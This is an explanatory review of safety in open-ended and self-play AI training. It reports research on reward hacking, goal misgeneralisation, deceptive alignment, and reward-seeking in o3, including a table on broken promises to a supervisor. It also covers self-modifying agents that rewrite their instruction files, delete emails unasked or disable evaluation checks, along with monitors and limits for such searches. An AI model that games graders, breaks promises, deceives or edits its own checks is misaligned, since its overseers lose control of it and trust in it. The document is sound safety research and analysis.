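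The second check makes sense because judging a task is often easier than inventing one. But the judge is still a proxy for human interest, and may be a weak one. When Earle and colleagues let vision-language models choose images in a rebuilt Picbreeder, the results were only slightly better than with random choices. Selecting pictures is different from selecting robot tasks, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to include a generator with a random judge as a control. The designer still chooses the simulator, the judge and the wording of its instructions.

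### Language models that set their own problems

In 2025, several groups had language models write problems for themselves. The best-known system is the one that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe. A single model sets problems and solves them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1, with the input 3 and the output 10. The solver may have to do one of three things:

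- Predict the output from the program and the input.
- Find an input that gives the output 10 (both 3 and −3 are correct).
- Write the program, given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. Further pairs, which the solver does not see, test the answer.

The problem-setter sees some earlier problems and has to write a different one. The system runs the new program to get the right answer, so no person has to supply it. If the solver then succeeds in a share s̄ of its attempts, the problem-setter's reward is

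$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar s = 0 \text{ or } \bar s = 1 \\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula rates most highly the problems that the solver almost always gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours problems of moderate difficulty. In effect it measures regret, because a perfect solver would score 1 on a problem with a single correct output, and 1 − s̄ is the gap between that score and the solver's own.

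This works only if a perfect solver could score 1. A program that prints a random digit would keep giving the problem-setter a reward of about 0.9, because no solver can guess the digit more than a tenth of the time. Curiosity rewards have the same flaw in the television problem. Absolute Zero therefore runs every program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. One model trained on human-written problems scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8. Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters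 gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that uses human-written problems.

Training the model to set better problems contributed little. In a test with another 7-billion-parameter model, the full system raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems and prompted it to write them, it still reached 45.4, about 80% of the gain. Showing the problem-setter its earlier problems mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without them.

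Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", in which the Llama model wrote while reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several similarly worrying passages, but do not report how common they were or whether the model wrote such things before the training. The passages are a good reason to monitor such systems, but weak evidence that training on self-set problems gives a model bad goals.

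The "zero" in the name refers to the number of problems people supplied. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The designers also chose the three kinds of task, the Python interpreter that checks them, a list of forbidden software packages and the rewards. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes further by starting from two random networks. One writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any computation, and the other learns to predict their output. The designers impose much less structure on the problems, although they still choose the machine and the rewards.

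Systems that cannot check answers by running a program need something else to check them against. According to *Learning What to Practice*, Agent0 trains on the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on, while SPICE takes questions and reference answers from documents. *Search Self-play* (2025) also checks answers against retrieved material, on the grounds that earlier methods could not go beyond the model's own knowledge.

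### Collapse and stagnation

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied why such training often breaks down. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to set and solve problems about the output of programs, with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They also varied the rewards. Some solvers earned reward for giving the true output, and others for giving answers that agreed with the rest of their 16 attempts. They measured difficulty by comparing the solver's answers with either the true output or the output the problem-setter had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one answer.

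| Difficulty measured against | Solver rewarded for | Python, filter | Python, no filter | Tiny language, filter | Tiny language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The figures are accuracies on separate test problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language. Every combination of rewards led to improvement with the filter, but all of them collapsed in Python without it. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. A solver rewarded for correct answers cannot learn from programs whose output keeps changing. In the tiny language, where outputs never change, the solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its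 starting level.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than refining the rewards. That fits their results, but they tried only a few rewards. Their formula gives the problem-setter the highest reward for problems the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for these. A better reward might have delayed the collapse.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice from the average over several kinds of test. When the filter admitted 40% of the invalid programs, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004, but the average was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value.

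Even with a perfect filter, learning eventually stopped. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly while training reused stored problems, and hardly at all after about step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the new problems were suitable for the training pool. Relaxing the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in problems from outside.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that self-play can also stagnate because the problem-setter learns to hack its reward. They used a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, which lets a computer check every proof. For each unsolved theorem, the problem-setter wrote an easier, related one and earned reward if the solver proved it in some attempts but not too many. Late in training, more than 80% of the problem-setter's theorems had conclusions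 of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Such theorems are hard because they are awkward, and practising on them teaches the solver little.

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, a copy of the same model which scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward is multiplied by this score. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small, given that they advise caution about any below 1.1 points. The full system did about 7% better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems.

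Tying the problems to the unsolved theorems mattered much more than the guide did. When the problem-setter was not given those theorems, it still produced many difficult problems, but the solver proved no more of the theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. This counts against the view that a search does best when it ignores its goal. In POET, training on unplanned courses helped walkers with one another's courses, but the courses did not have to prepare them for targets fixed in advance.

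An untrained problem-setter did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it did worse than a trained one because the solver soon mastered every problem it proposed. One common method of training the solver made it so uniform that it proved each theorem either always or never. The problem-setter got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Losing rare solutions, already a problem with a fixed set of tasks, therefore also cuts off the supply of new tasks.

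After generating 6.3 million solutions, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts per theorem. That is impressive for its size, but the small model made about 1,900 attempts per original theorem, counting attempts on the invented ones.

The guide does not learn. Bailey and colleagues wrote its prompt by reading generated theorems during a long trial run, noting their flaws, and instructing the guide to score theorems with those flaws lower. They expect a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

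## Finding out what the trained agents pursue

An agent can solve nearly every task a search gives it while pursuing something its designer never intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It still got past the obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities.

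The explicit incentive in this game was the coin, and the agent incentive was apparently something like running right. Both lead to the same actions when the coin is at the right-hand end, so more training on the original levels would not have revealed the difference or rewarded the agent for changing.

### What evolution rewarded and what people want

Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example of such a gap. Evolution's explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, while people's agent incentives include hunger and sexual desire, which usually led their ancestors to do both.

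Such proxies are useful because an animal can't work out which of its actions will leave it the most descendants, but it can feel hunger within hours of going without food. Hunger was a good guide when food was scarce, but it leads to obesity where food is cheap and plentiful. Ecoffet and colleagues note that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire, another proxy, without having children.

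Whether a gap between the explicit incentive and the agent incentive is bad depends on whose goals we judge it by. Obesity is a failure by evolution's standard and usually by the person's own. Birth control, which people use to live as they want, is a failure only by evolution's standard.

Ecoffet and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from this. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether they were worth following. A society organised only to maximise reproduction would get rid of most art, love and justice as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because people came to pursue more than what evolution rewarded. The designer of an open-ended search might want its agents to go beyond their rewards in the same way.

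### Learned optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues treat the same gap as a central danger when one search produces another. A trained network might itself consider possible actions and choose the one that scores best on some internal criterion, as a chess player does when looking ahead. Training shapes that criterion only indirectly, by favouring networks that act well in the training environment.

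Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why varied training makes such networks more likely. Suppose that a search has a total of P units of optimisation to spend on N kinds of situation. It can spend x units on a general ability to plan, which brings a benefit f(x) in every situation, and divide the rest evenly among rules that each work in only one. The best split is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P-x}{N} + f(x)\right]$$

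For example, if P is 100 and f(x) is √x, the best x is N²/4. The search should then spend one unit on planning when there are two kinds of situation, 25 when there are ten, and all 100 when there are 20.

Planning makes a wrong goal more dangerous. In a new environment, an agent that follows fixed rules will often stop working, but one that can plan may find effective ways to pursue the wrong goal. The worst case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. (Unlike a deceptive objective, this involves an agent that is misleading someone.) An agent might have a goal that extends beyond the current task, understand that training could change that goal, and expect training to end. It would then have a reason to behave as its designers want until training ended.

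### Does the hopeful reading survive?

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong set out in the early 2010s, holds that an agent's capability and its goals can vary independently. In the standard example, a superintelligent agent turns the planet's resources into paperclips. It may understand that its designers wanted something else and that paperclips are trivial by human standards, but this gives it no motive to stop.

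If the thesis is correct, intelligence alone won't lead an agent to replace a bad goal with a better one. When people question one desire, they judge it by others, such as sympathy or a sense of fairness, many of which also evolved. An agent without such desires could examine its goal just as carefully and still keep it.

People are also biased when they approve of how their goals diverged from evolution's, because they judge the result by the goals they ended up with. If evolution had produced creatures that wanted to make paperclips, those creatures would presumably approve just as much.

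But the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones a particular kind of training tends to produce. A model that learns from human writing may acquire something like sympathy, and reflection might then improve its goals. So the hopeful reading is still possible, but it depends on what else the agent wants. The designer needs evidence about those other wants before relying on reflection to improve the agent's goals.

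The hopeful reading has another problem if the search keeps running. Suppose half the agents have come to pursue something better than the explicit incentive, at the expense of their score, and therefore leave 10% fewer offspring per generation than the others. If their offspring inherit the same tendency, their share falls to about 0.5% after 50 generations. Unless the designer stops the search or changes what it rewards, selection will tend to remove these agents.

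### Models that aim at the grader

An agent can also pursue the explicit incentive too faithfully. A language model may learn that an automated grader scores its work and then try to give the grader whatever it rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeker might never hack if honest work scores best, and a model might hack out of habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all.

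Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score and a model that tries to help the user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable because models sometimes recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should do what users wanted because graders would reward that.

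Their method takes three steps:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world in which the grader rewards one thing and users or developers want the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two sides' preferences are swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

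The documents describe only what each side prefers, so the model cannot copy descriptions of how AI models behave. The opposing preferences also matter because the documents in an earlier version described only one side, and models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. So a model that started writing its loops the way the grader liked might have been trying to please the user.

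Suppose that f is some feature of the output, such as double quotation marks instead of single ones. R₁ is how often f appears when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, and R₂ is how often it appears when their preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model agrees with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure from levelling off when a feature is already very common or very rare.

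Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on trivial points of programming style. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, developers and a fictional European law, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model had not just become more obedient to everybody.

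They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the formula, these differences correspond to about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading ones that described a grader that rewards completing the task, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is reassuring only while it holds that belief.

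### How far the result extends

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Averaged over comparisons, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. According to their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a second model that Redwood had trained to hack changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

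This makes it fairly convincing that the method measures what it is supposed to, but it is less clear how common reward-seeking is. The main result comes from one training run, and it doesn't describe the released o3 or models that have had safety training. The trend varied between evaluations, and in some the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favours the grader. The method doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect another goal, as in deceptive alignment.

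In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The result is good evidence that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seekers. It doesn't refute the finding about o3, because the two models differ in many ways, including their training tasks and probably the amount of reinforcement learning.

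Reading a model's reasoning only partly reveals what it pursues. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internals of its model Claude Fable 5. Unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward, which suggests that the representation helped the model score well.

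### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

More varied training can correct some wrong goals. If the coin appears in different places during training, always running right stops working. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. But variety cannot distinguish an agent that aims at the coin from one that aims at whatever the grader rewards, because both will go for the coin wherever it is.

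A post called *Physics of RL* goes further and proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. It uses a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The average reward in one environment is then

$$\bar R = pS + (1-p)L$$

where p is the probability of reasoning about reward, S is the average reward when the agent does so, and L is the average reward when it relies on what it has learned about that particular environment, which the post calls its local skill.

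The post writes p, S and L as sigmoid functions of adjustable parameters. If training uses gradient ascent with the same learning rate for each parameter, the push towards reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(S − L), and the push towards better local skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L). If p is 0.01, S is 0.6 and L is 0.3, the push towards reward-seeking is about 0.003 and the push towards local skill is about 0.21, or 70 times as strong. In a single environment, the agent will probably learn the task before reward-seeking becomes common, and once L exceeds S, training no longer favours reward-seeking.

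If the same amount of training is divided among 70 environments and local skills don't transfer, each skill gets only a seventieth of the training. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, it benefits from all of it, and training initially pushes toward both equally. With more environments, reward-seeking has the advantage from the start. In the post's simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win grew as a power of its initial rarity, so halving its initial probability multiplied that number by a roughly constant factor.

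This argument assumes that reasoning about reward helps at first and transfers at least as well as local skills do. *Physics of RL* also treats the two as separate, although an agent that knows what the grader rewards still needs the skill to produce it. One reader objected that if reward-seeking merely exploits local skill, training shouldn't favour it. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and is not reward-seeking. This is probably the most important qualification, because varied training favours all widely useful strategies, including many that the designer wants.

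In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and check it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, and reward-seeking may be one of them. The reasoning is the same as in the calculation with 70 environments, since adding environments leaves less training for each one while general strategies still benefit from all the training.

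### What this means for open-ended training

Open-ended training is especially prone to this problem because it can generate thousands of different environments. The concern applies to language models that can reason about how their work will be scored, such as those that set their own problems. The walkers in POET are not at risk because their small networks cannot represent a grader.

The tasks may also be less varied than they look. A system can invent thousands of programming problems but grade every answer in the same way. Knowing how the grader works then helps with all of the problems, even though each requires different knowledge to solve. Varying the graders too would make it less useful to learn the quirks of any one of them, but a model could still score well by working out what each new grader rewards.

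Automated scorers can also reward the wrong action much more consistently than people would. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes where a scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task, so finishing always earns a reward, even if the agent broke a rule to do it. Suppose human judges would approve of breaking a rule to finish a task in only 10% of situations. If 80% of training happens in such sandboxes and people judge the rest, breaking the rule to finish earns a reward 82% of the time. Adding more such sandboxes makes the training more varied but brings that figure closer to 100%.

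Some open-ended searches have no grader, but agents may still come to care about whatever gets them selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. For example, an agent might care about whether its developers keep using it rather than about its score on the current task. A test that checks only whether an agent cares about the grader could miss such a motive.

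### How cheating could spread between agents

Agents may also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Sheth and colleagues warn that a group of agents can settle into harmful behaviour even when each agent's incentives are harmless.

Cheating might spread between agents if one that is honest on its own sees a teammate's cheat accepted and copies it. Rejecting the cheat might not prevent this, because seeing it could be enough to give the other agent the idea. If cheating does spread this way, testing agents one at a time would miss it.

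This possibility matters for searches that show agents earlier work, such as AlphaEvolve, which prompts its language model with programs from its archive. If one of those programs exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the model may copy the exploit. Giving the program a low score may not prevent this if the model can still read it, so it is safer to keep known exploits out of the prompt.

### Agents that change themselves

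An agent that passes every test may still change afterwards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shuai Shao and colleagues (2025) compared agents before and after the agents improved themselves by training their own models, accumulating memories, making tools or changing their workflows. They found new risks in all four cases. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first but only about 54% after building up a memory of its earlier work, although nothing in that process rewarded it for accepting them.

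In another example, a customer service agent had records showing that refunds earned it good ratings, and it began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. This is a kind of reward-seeking, but the agent's language model needn't have changed, because the agent was consulting its records and doing more of what had scored well.

Comparing an agent before and after a change doesn't show what caused the difference. A long memory might weaken an agent's safety training because of what it contains or because it takes up so much of the prompt. Repeat tests should include a copy with an equally long memory of irrelevant material to separate these explanations. If the memory is the cause, deleting it should restore the original behaviour, and deleting a memory is much easier than repairing a model whose parameters have changed.

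Agents can also drift from their goals during long tasks without modifying themselves. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. This drift is a useful baseline for studying a self-modifying agent, because its behaviour might have changed over a long task even without modifying itself.

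Evidence from real use is more anecdotal. Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file defining its behaviour, and its user noticed only two weeks later. In the other, an agent deleted emails without asking because its working memory had filled up and it had lost an instruction to confirm first. The second incident is better described as a memory failure than as a new goal. Neither report can show how often such incidents happen.

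Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety check on one version of an agent does not show that later versions are safe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly argues that motives are likely to be unstable during deployment and to spread between copies of an agent through shared text. Self-modification can also affect the tests, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled a check by removing the markers the check used.

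### Tests for each kind of search

In a directed search, the designer can start by listing what always accompanied the reward during training, then separate each item from the reward in turn. The coin test works because someone thought to move the coin away from the right-hand end of the level. A new level that left it there would differ from the training levels but would not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. Before running a test, the designer should therefore write down what each suspected goal would lead the agent to do and check that the predictions differ.

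Finding out what trained agents pursue is harder in an open-ended search, because nobody chose most of the environments and it may be unclear what they have in common. One option is to test agents in environments from distant branches of the search. In Tierra, removing a parasite's neighbours would quickly show that it needs them to reproduce. For language-model agents, the designer should test them both alone and with a cheating teammate, since an agent that is honest alone may not be honest in a group.

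Testing whether an agent pursues reward or the intended goal requires a case in which the grader rewards the wrong outcome. For a cleaning robot, that could be a room where the sensor reports a clean floor but the camera shows dirt. If the robot stops cleaning, it may be pursuing the sensor reading, although it might just rely on the sensor more than the camera to judge whether the floor is clean. For a language model that might recognise a staged test, the contrasting documents of Højmark and colleagues are a better choice. This method requires access to the model's training, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

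Comparing versions of an agent from different stages of training can reveal when a motive appeared. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during the initial training on text, rose when the model learned from example answers, dropped sharply when it learned from preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Testing only the finished model would have missed the drop, which is a clue to what might reduce the behaviour.

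The differences have to be large enough to measure. The honesty experiment with o3 used about 300 trials per condition, so the 62-point increase in the gap between the early and late versions has a margin of error of roughly nine points from sampling alone. That many trials is enough to detect a change of this size, but not a change of five points. The margin leaves out variation between training runs on the documents, which a designer can estimate only by repeating the training.

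An open-ended search has no single sequence of versions, so the comparison should follow lines of descent and include several branches. An archive makes this easier by preserving the ancestors. If an agent modifies itself, the designer can keep a frozen copy of the original and, after each change, give both versions the same tests, which the agent can't edit. Sampling may still miss a rare branch. If none of 300 randomly chosen agents fails a test, up to 1% of the population could still fail it (at the 95% confidence level), or 100 agents in a population of 10,000.

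## Setting limits on an open-ended search

Tests of finished agents can miss a rare harmful one, so a designer may also want to stop the search from producing it. In a directed search, the designer can penalize the harm in the score. The designer of an open-ended search mostly sets the rules under which candidates live and reproduce. These rules can reliably affect the whole population without determining what any one member does. In Tierra, for example, Ray could favour long or short programs by changing how he shared out processor time, but he had no rule that would produce a particular kind of organism.

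Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists tell one another, which probably slows progress greatly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know which arrangement between these extremes would bring the most benefit for the least risk. They also think an open-ended search may have large-scale regularities that a designer could exploit, even if its details are chaotic.

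### Why one safety check is not enough

Sheth and colleagues use a formula to argue that checking a search once does not cover what it produces later. Let h(A) be the harm done by a product A, and let Mₜ be what an observer knows at time t. The observer's estimate of the risk from a product that appears at a later time t′ is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

The product is acceptable if this is no more than some limit ε. The check fails to cover the future if

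$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

Suppose that a point starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at each tick, depending on a coin toss. It does one unit of harm whenever it is at 3 or beyond, and the limit on risk is 0.05. The point can't reach 3 in two ticks, so the risk at each of those ticks is zero. At the third tick it is at 3 with probability 1/8, so the risk is 0.125, which is above the limit. A certificate based on the first two positions would be correct for those positions but couldn't be used to bound the risk at the third.

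A weakness of the formula is that both estimates use what the observer knows at time t. An observer who could calculate the later risk would already know that trouble was coming. A product that looks acceptable in advance and turns out not to be is more worrying, and for that case the second estimate should use later knowledge. Sheth and colleagues seem to have this case in mind too, judging by the wording around the formula.

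Their conclusion is hard to dispute, but it applies to anything that keeps changing, including a directed search that is still running. The check therefore has to be repeated. Someone who looks at the point only every fourth tick may find it already at 4, whereas looking after every tick would let them stop it at 2. The time between checks has to be shorter than the time the search takes to go from acceptable to harmful, which nobody knows in advance for a real system.

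### From less predictable to less safe

Sheth and colleagues also call open-ended systems inherently unpredictable. By definition, an observer who stops learning will always find some later product harder to predict, and they infer that people cannot reliably anticipate harmful ones. This inference also requires that the surprising products include harmful ones. A program that draws ever stranger pictures may be impossible to predict yet harmless, while a search that produces computer viruses could be dangerous even if its products were quite predictable. So unpredictability matters most when the products can do serious damage, and the designer has some control over whether they can.

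The definition also requires that an observer's predictions improve with continued watching. In the coin-tossing example, the error of an observer who stopped watching grows without limit, while an up-to-date observer's error about the next position is always 1. This is another reason to keep checking, although the improved predictions may still not be good enough.

Real systems may be more predictable than the definition implies. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models repeatedly changed a program, with no selection between versions. The researchers ran 120 of these chains of changes with one model and tested seven models in all. The chains kept returning to a small number of programs and structures. This makes the process easier to predict, but only because it has stopped exploring. Adding selection or an archive could change the result.

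Sheth and colleagues contrast this unpredictability with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for prediction. The reward is much more useful for predicting the agent's score than for predicting how the agent will earn it. For example, when Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, he got towers that fell over.

They make the stronger claim, without proof, that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act for its user. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days and a registry of over 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that software can grow faster than its security, but it includes no measure of novelty and no slower project for comparison.

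Making a search safer does not necessarily make it slower or less inventive. In the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the models often rewrote code that the search had already deleted. Preventing that could make a search faster and more inventive, with no obvious loss of safety. A trade-off does appear when some resource is fixed. If people can review 100 products a day and the search makes 1,000, the designer can slow the search, leave 900 unreviewed, or keep the products similar enough to judge in groups of ten. Better reviewing tools would ease the trade-off.

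Some researchers hope that groups of agents will regulate themselves, since cooperation can emerge without anyone imposing it. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run, and that groups can also amplify failures. Others see open-ended search as a safety tool because it can generate varied attacks and test cases. Lehman suggests, for instance, that POET's obstacle courses could serve as a test suite for other controllers. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say that the search itself still needs analysis.

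Sceptics object that limits on an open-ended search will either fail or destroy what makes it valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want broad restrictions, and that finding risks early can prevent an overreaction later. That is sensible as policy, but it does not show whether the limits would work.

### What each limit costs

A designer can start by restricting which candidates may reproduce. A minimal criterion could deny offspring to any robot that hits a person, however novel its behaviour, or the search could stay close to behaviours already known to be safe. Either rule may remove useful stepping stones, since the descendants of a clumsy robot may be careful. These rules also apply only after a robot has been tested. Lehman points out that even if the score correctly penalises breaking vases, a robot may have to break some before it learns not to. To prevent that, the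 designer needs a model of the world that recognises catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that could cause one, or a person who can intervene in time.

Another option is to limit how much can change at each step. Lehman suggests keeping mutations small, assuming that a child that closely resembles a safe parent is more likely to be safe. Sheth and colleagues propose budgets for added novelty or complexity, so that reviewers can keep up. Such limits slow the search, and small changes can still add up. If each generation can be 1% larger than the last, 500 generations allow growth by a factor of about 145. Measuring the distance from an approved original instead of from the parent would prevent this drift, but the search could then never go beyond a set distance from that original. A small edit can also have a large effect. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that disabled a check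 was only two changes away from the original code.

People who select candidates by hand can notice harms that nobody thought to write into a rule. But the work is monotonous, and Lehman notes that fatigue makes it hard to scale. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. At a minute each, reviewing them would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A lightweight automatic monitor that passed on the most suspicious 1% would cut this to about a month. But the reviewer would never see what the monitor missed, and the search might come to produce harmful candidates that the monitor doesn't flag. People who judge too quickly can be fooled in the same way. In one of Lehman's examples, a cleaning robot judged only by a quick glance at the room hides the mess under a rug.

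Protecting the evaluator is comparatively easy. The system in *AgentGA* (2026), which evolves the starting material given to coding agents, makes its evaluation code read-only. It also computes a hash of the protocol files, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do, before and after each run. The hashes alone would miss a change that was reversed before the run ended. The designer also has to protect the evidence the evaluator relies on, such as the markers the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed.

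A fixed evaluator can also become outdated as the search reaches new kinds of product. Sheth and colleagues therefore want oversight that evolves alongside the search, which is hard to combine with an evaluator that nothing can change. One compromise is to let people update the evaluator between runs but give the search no access to it.

Isolation keeps failures harmless while the search is running. The designer can run the search in a simulation, cut off network access and forbid actions in the real world. But Lehman notes that the simulated worlds used to evolve robots usually contain nothing fragile or valuable, so researchers can't see whether a robot would damage such things. Adding vases and deep holes would help. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest evolving agents in one simulator and testing them in a more realistic one, or in a version of POET with altered physical constants. The product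 of a search is usually meant to be used, and even a good simulation protects people only until then.

The designer can also set a stopping rule, such as ending the search at a spending limit or at the first sign of a particular harm. The means of stopping must work without the agent's cooperation. When the OpenClaw agent began deleting emails, its user could not halt it remotely. Stopping at the first sign of harm may be too late if the harm is irreversible. A rule that ends unproductive runs may also end one that is about to succeed.

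### Filling only the wanted cells

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for a more ambitious kind of control, which they call selective discovery. It uses MAP-Elites with one cell for each kind of picture, and an image recogniser scores how well a picture fits its cell. The designer names some cells to fill and others to avoid. For example, the search might have to produce convincing pictures of dogs and boats without ever evaluating a convincing picture of a gun. The designer steers the search by choosing which of the stored pictures become parents. This might work if, for example, pictures of animals tend to mutate into pictures of other animals.

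MAP-Elites has to evaluate a candidate to determine which cell it belongs in. To avoid evaluating any unwanted candidates, the search needs a filter that predicts the cell beforehand. Suppose that 10,000 mutations would produce 100 unwanted candidates. For a 95% chance of evaluating none of them, the filter can have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting each one through. It would also have to remain that accurate on candidates unlike those in its training data. A stricter filter is safer but rejects more harmless stepping stones.

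Sheth and colleagues point to methods from reinforcement learning that address part of this problem. A statistical model estimates how harmful an untested candidate might be, with a margin of error, and the program tests the candidate only if the harm would be acceptable even at the high end of that margin. Each result improves the estimates for similar candidates, so the set known to be safe can grow. However, the search cannot reach even very good candidates if it would have to test dangerous ones along the way.

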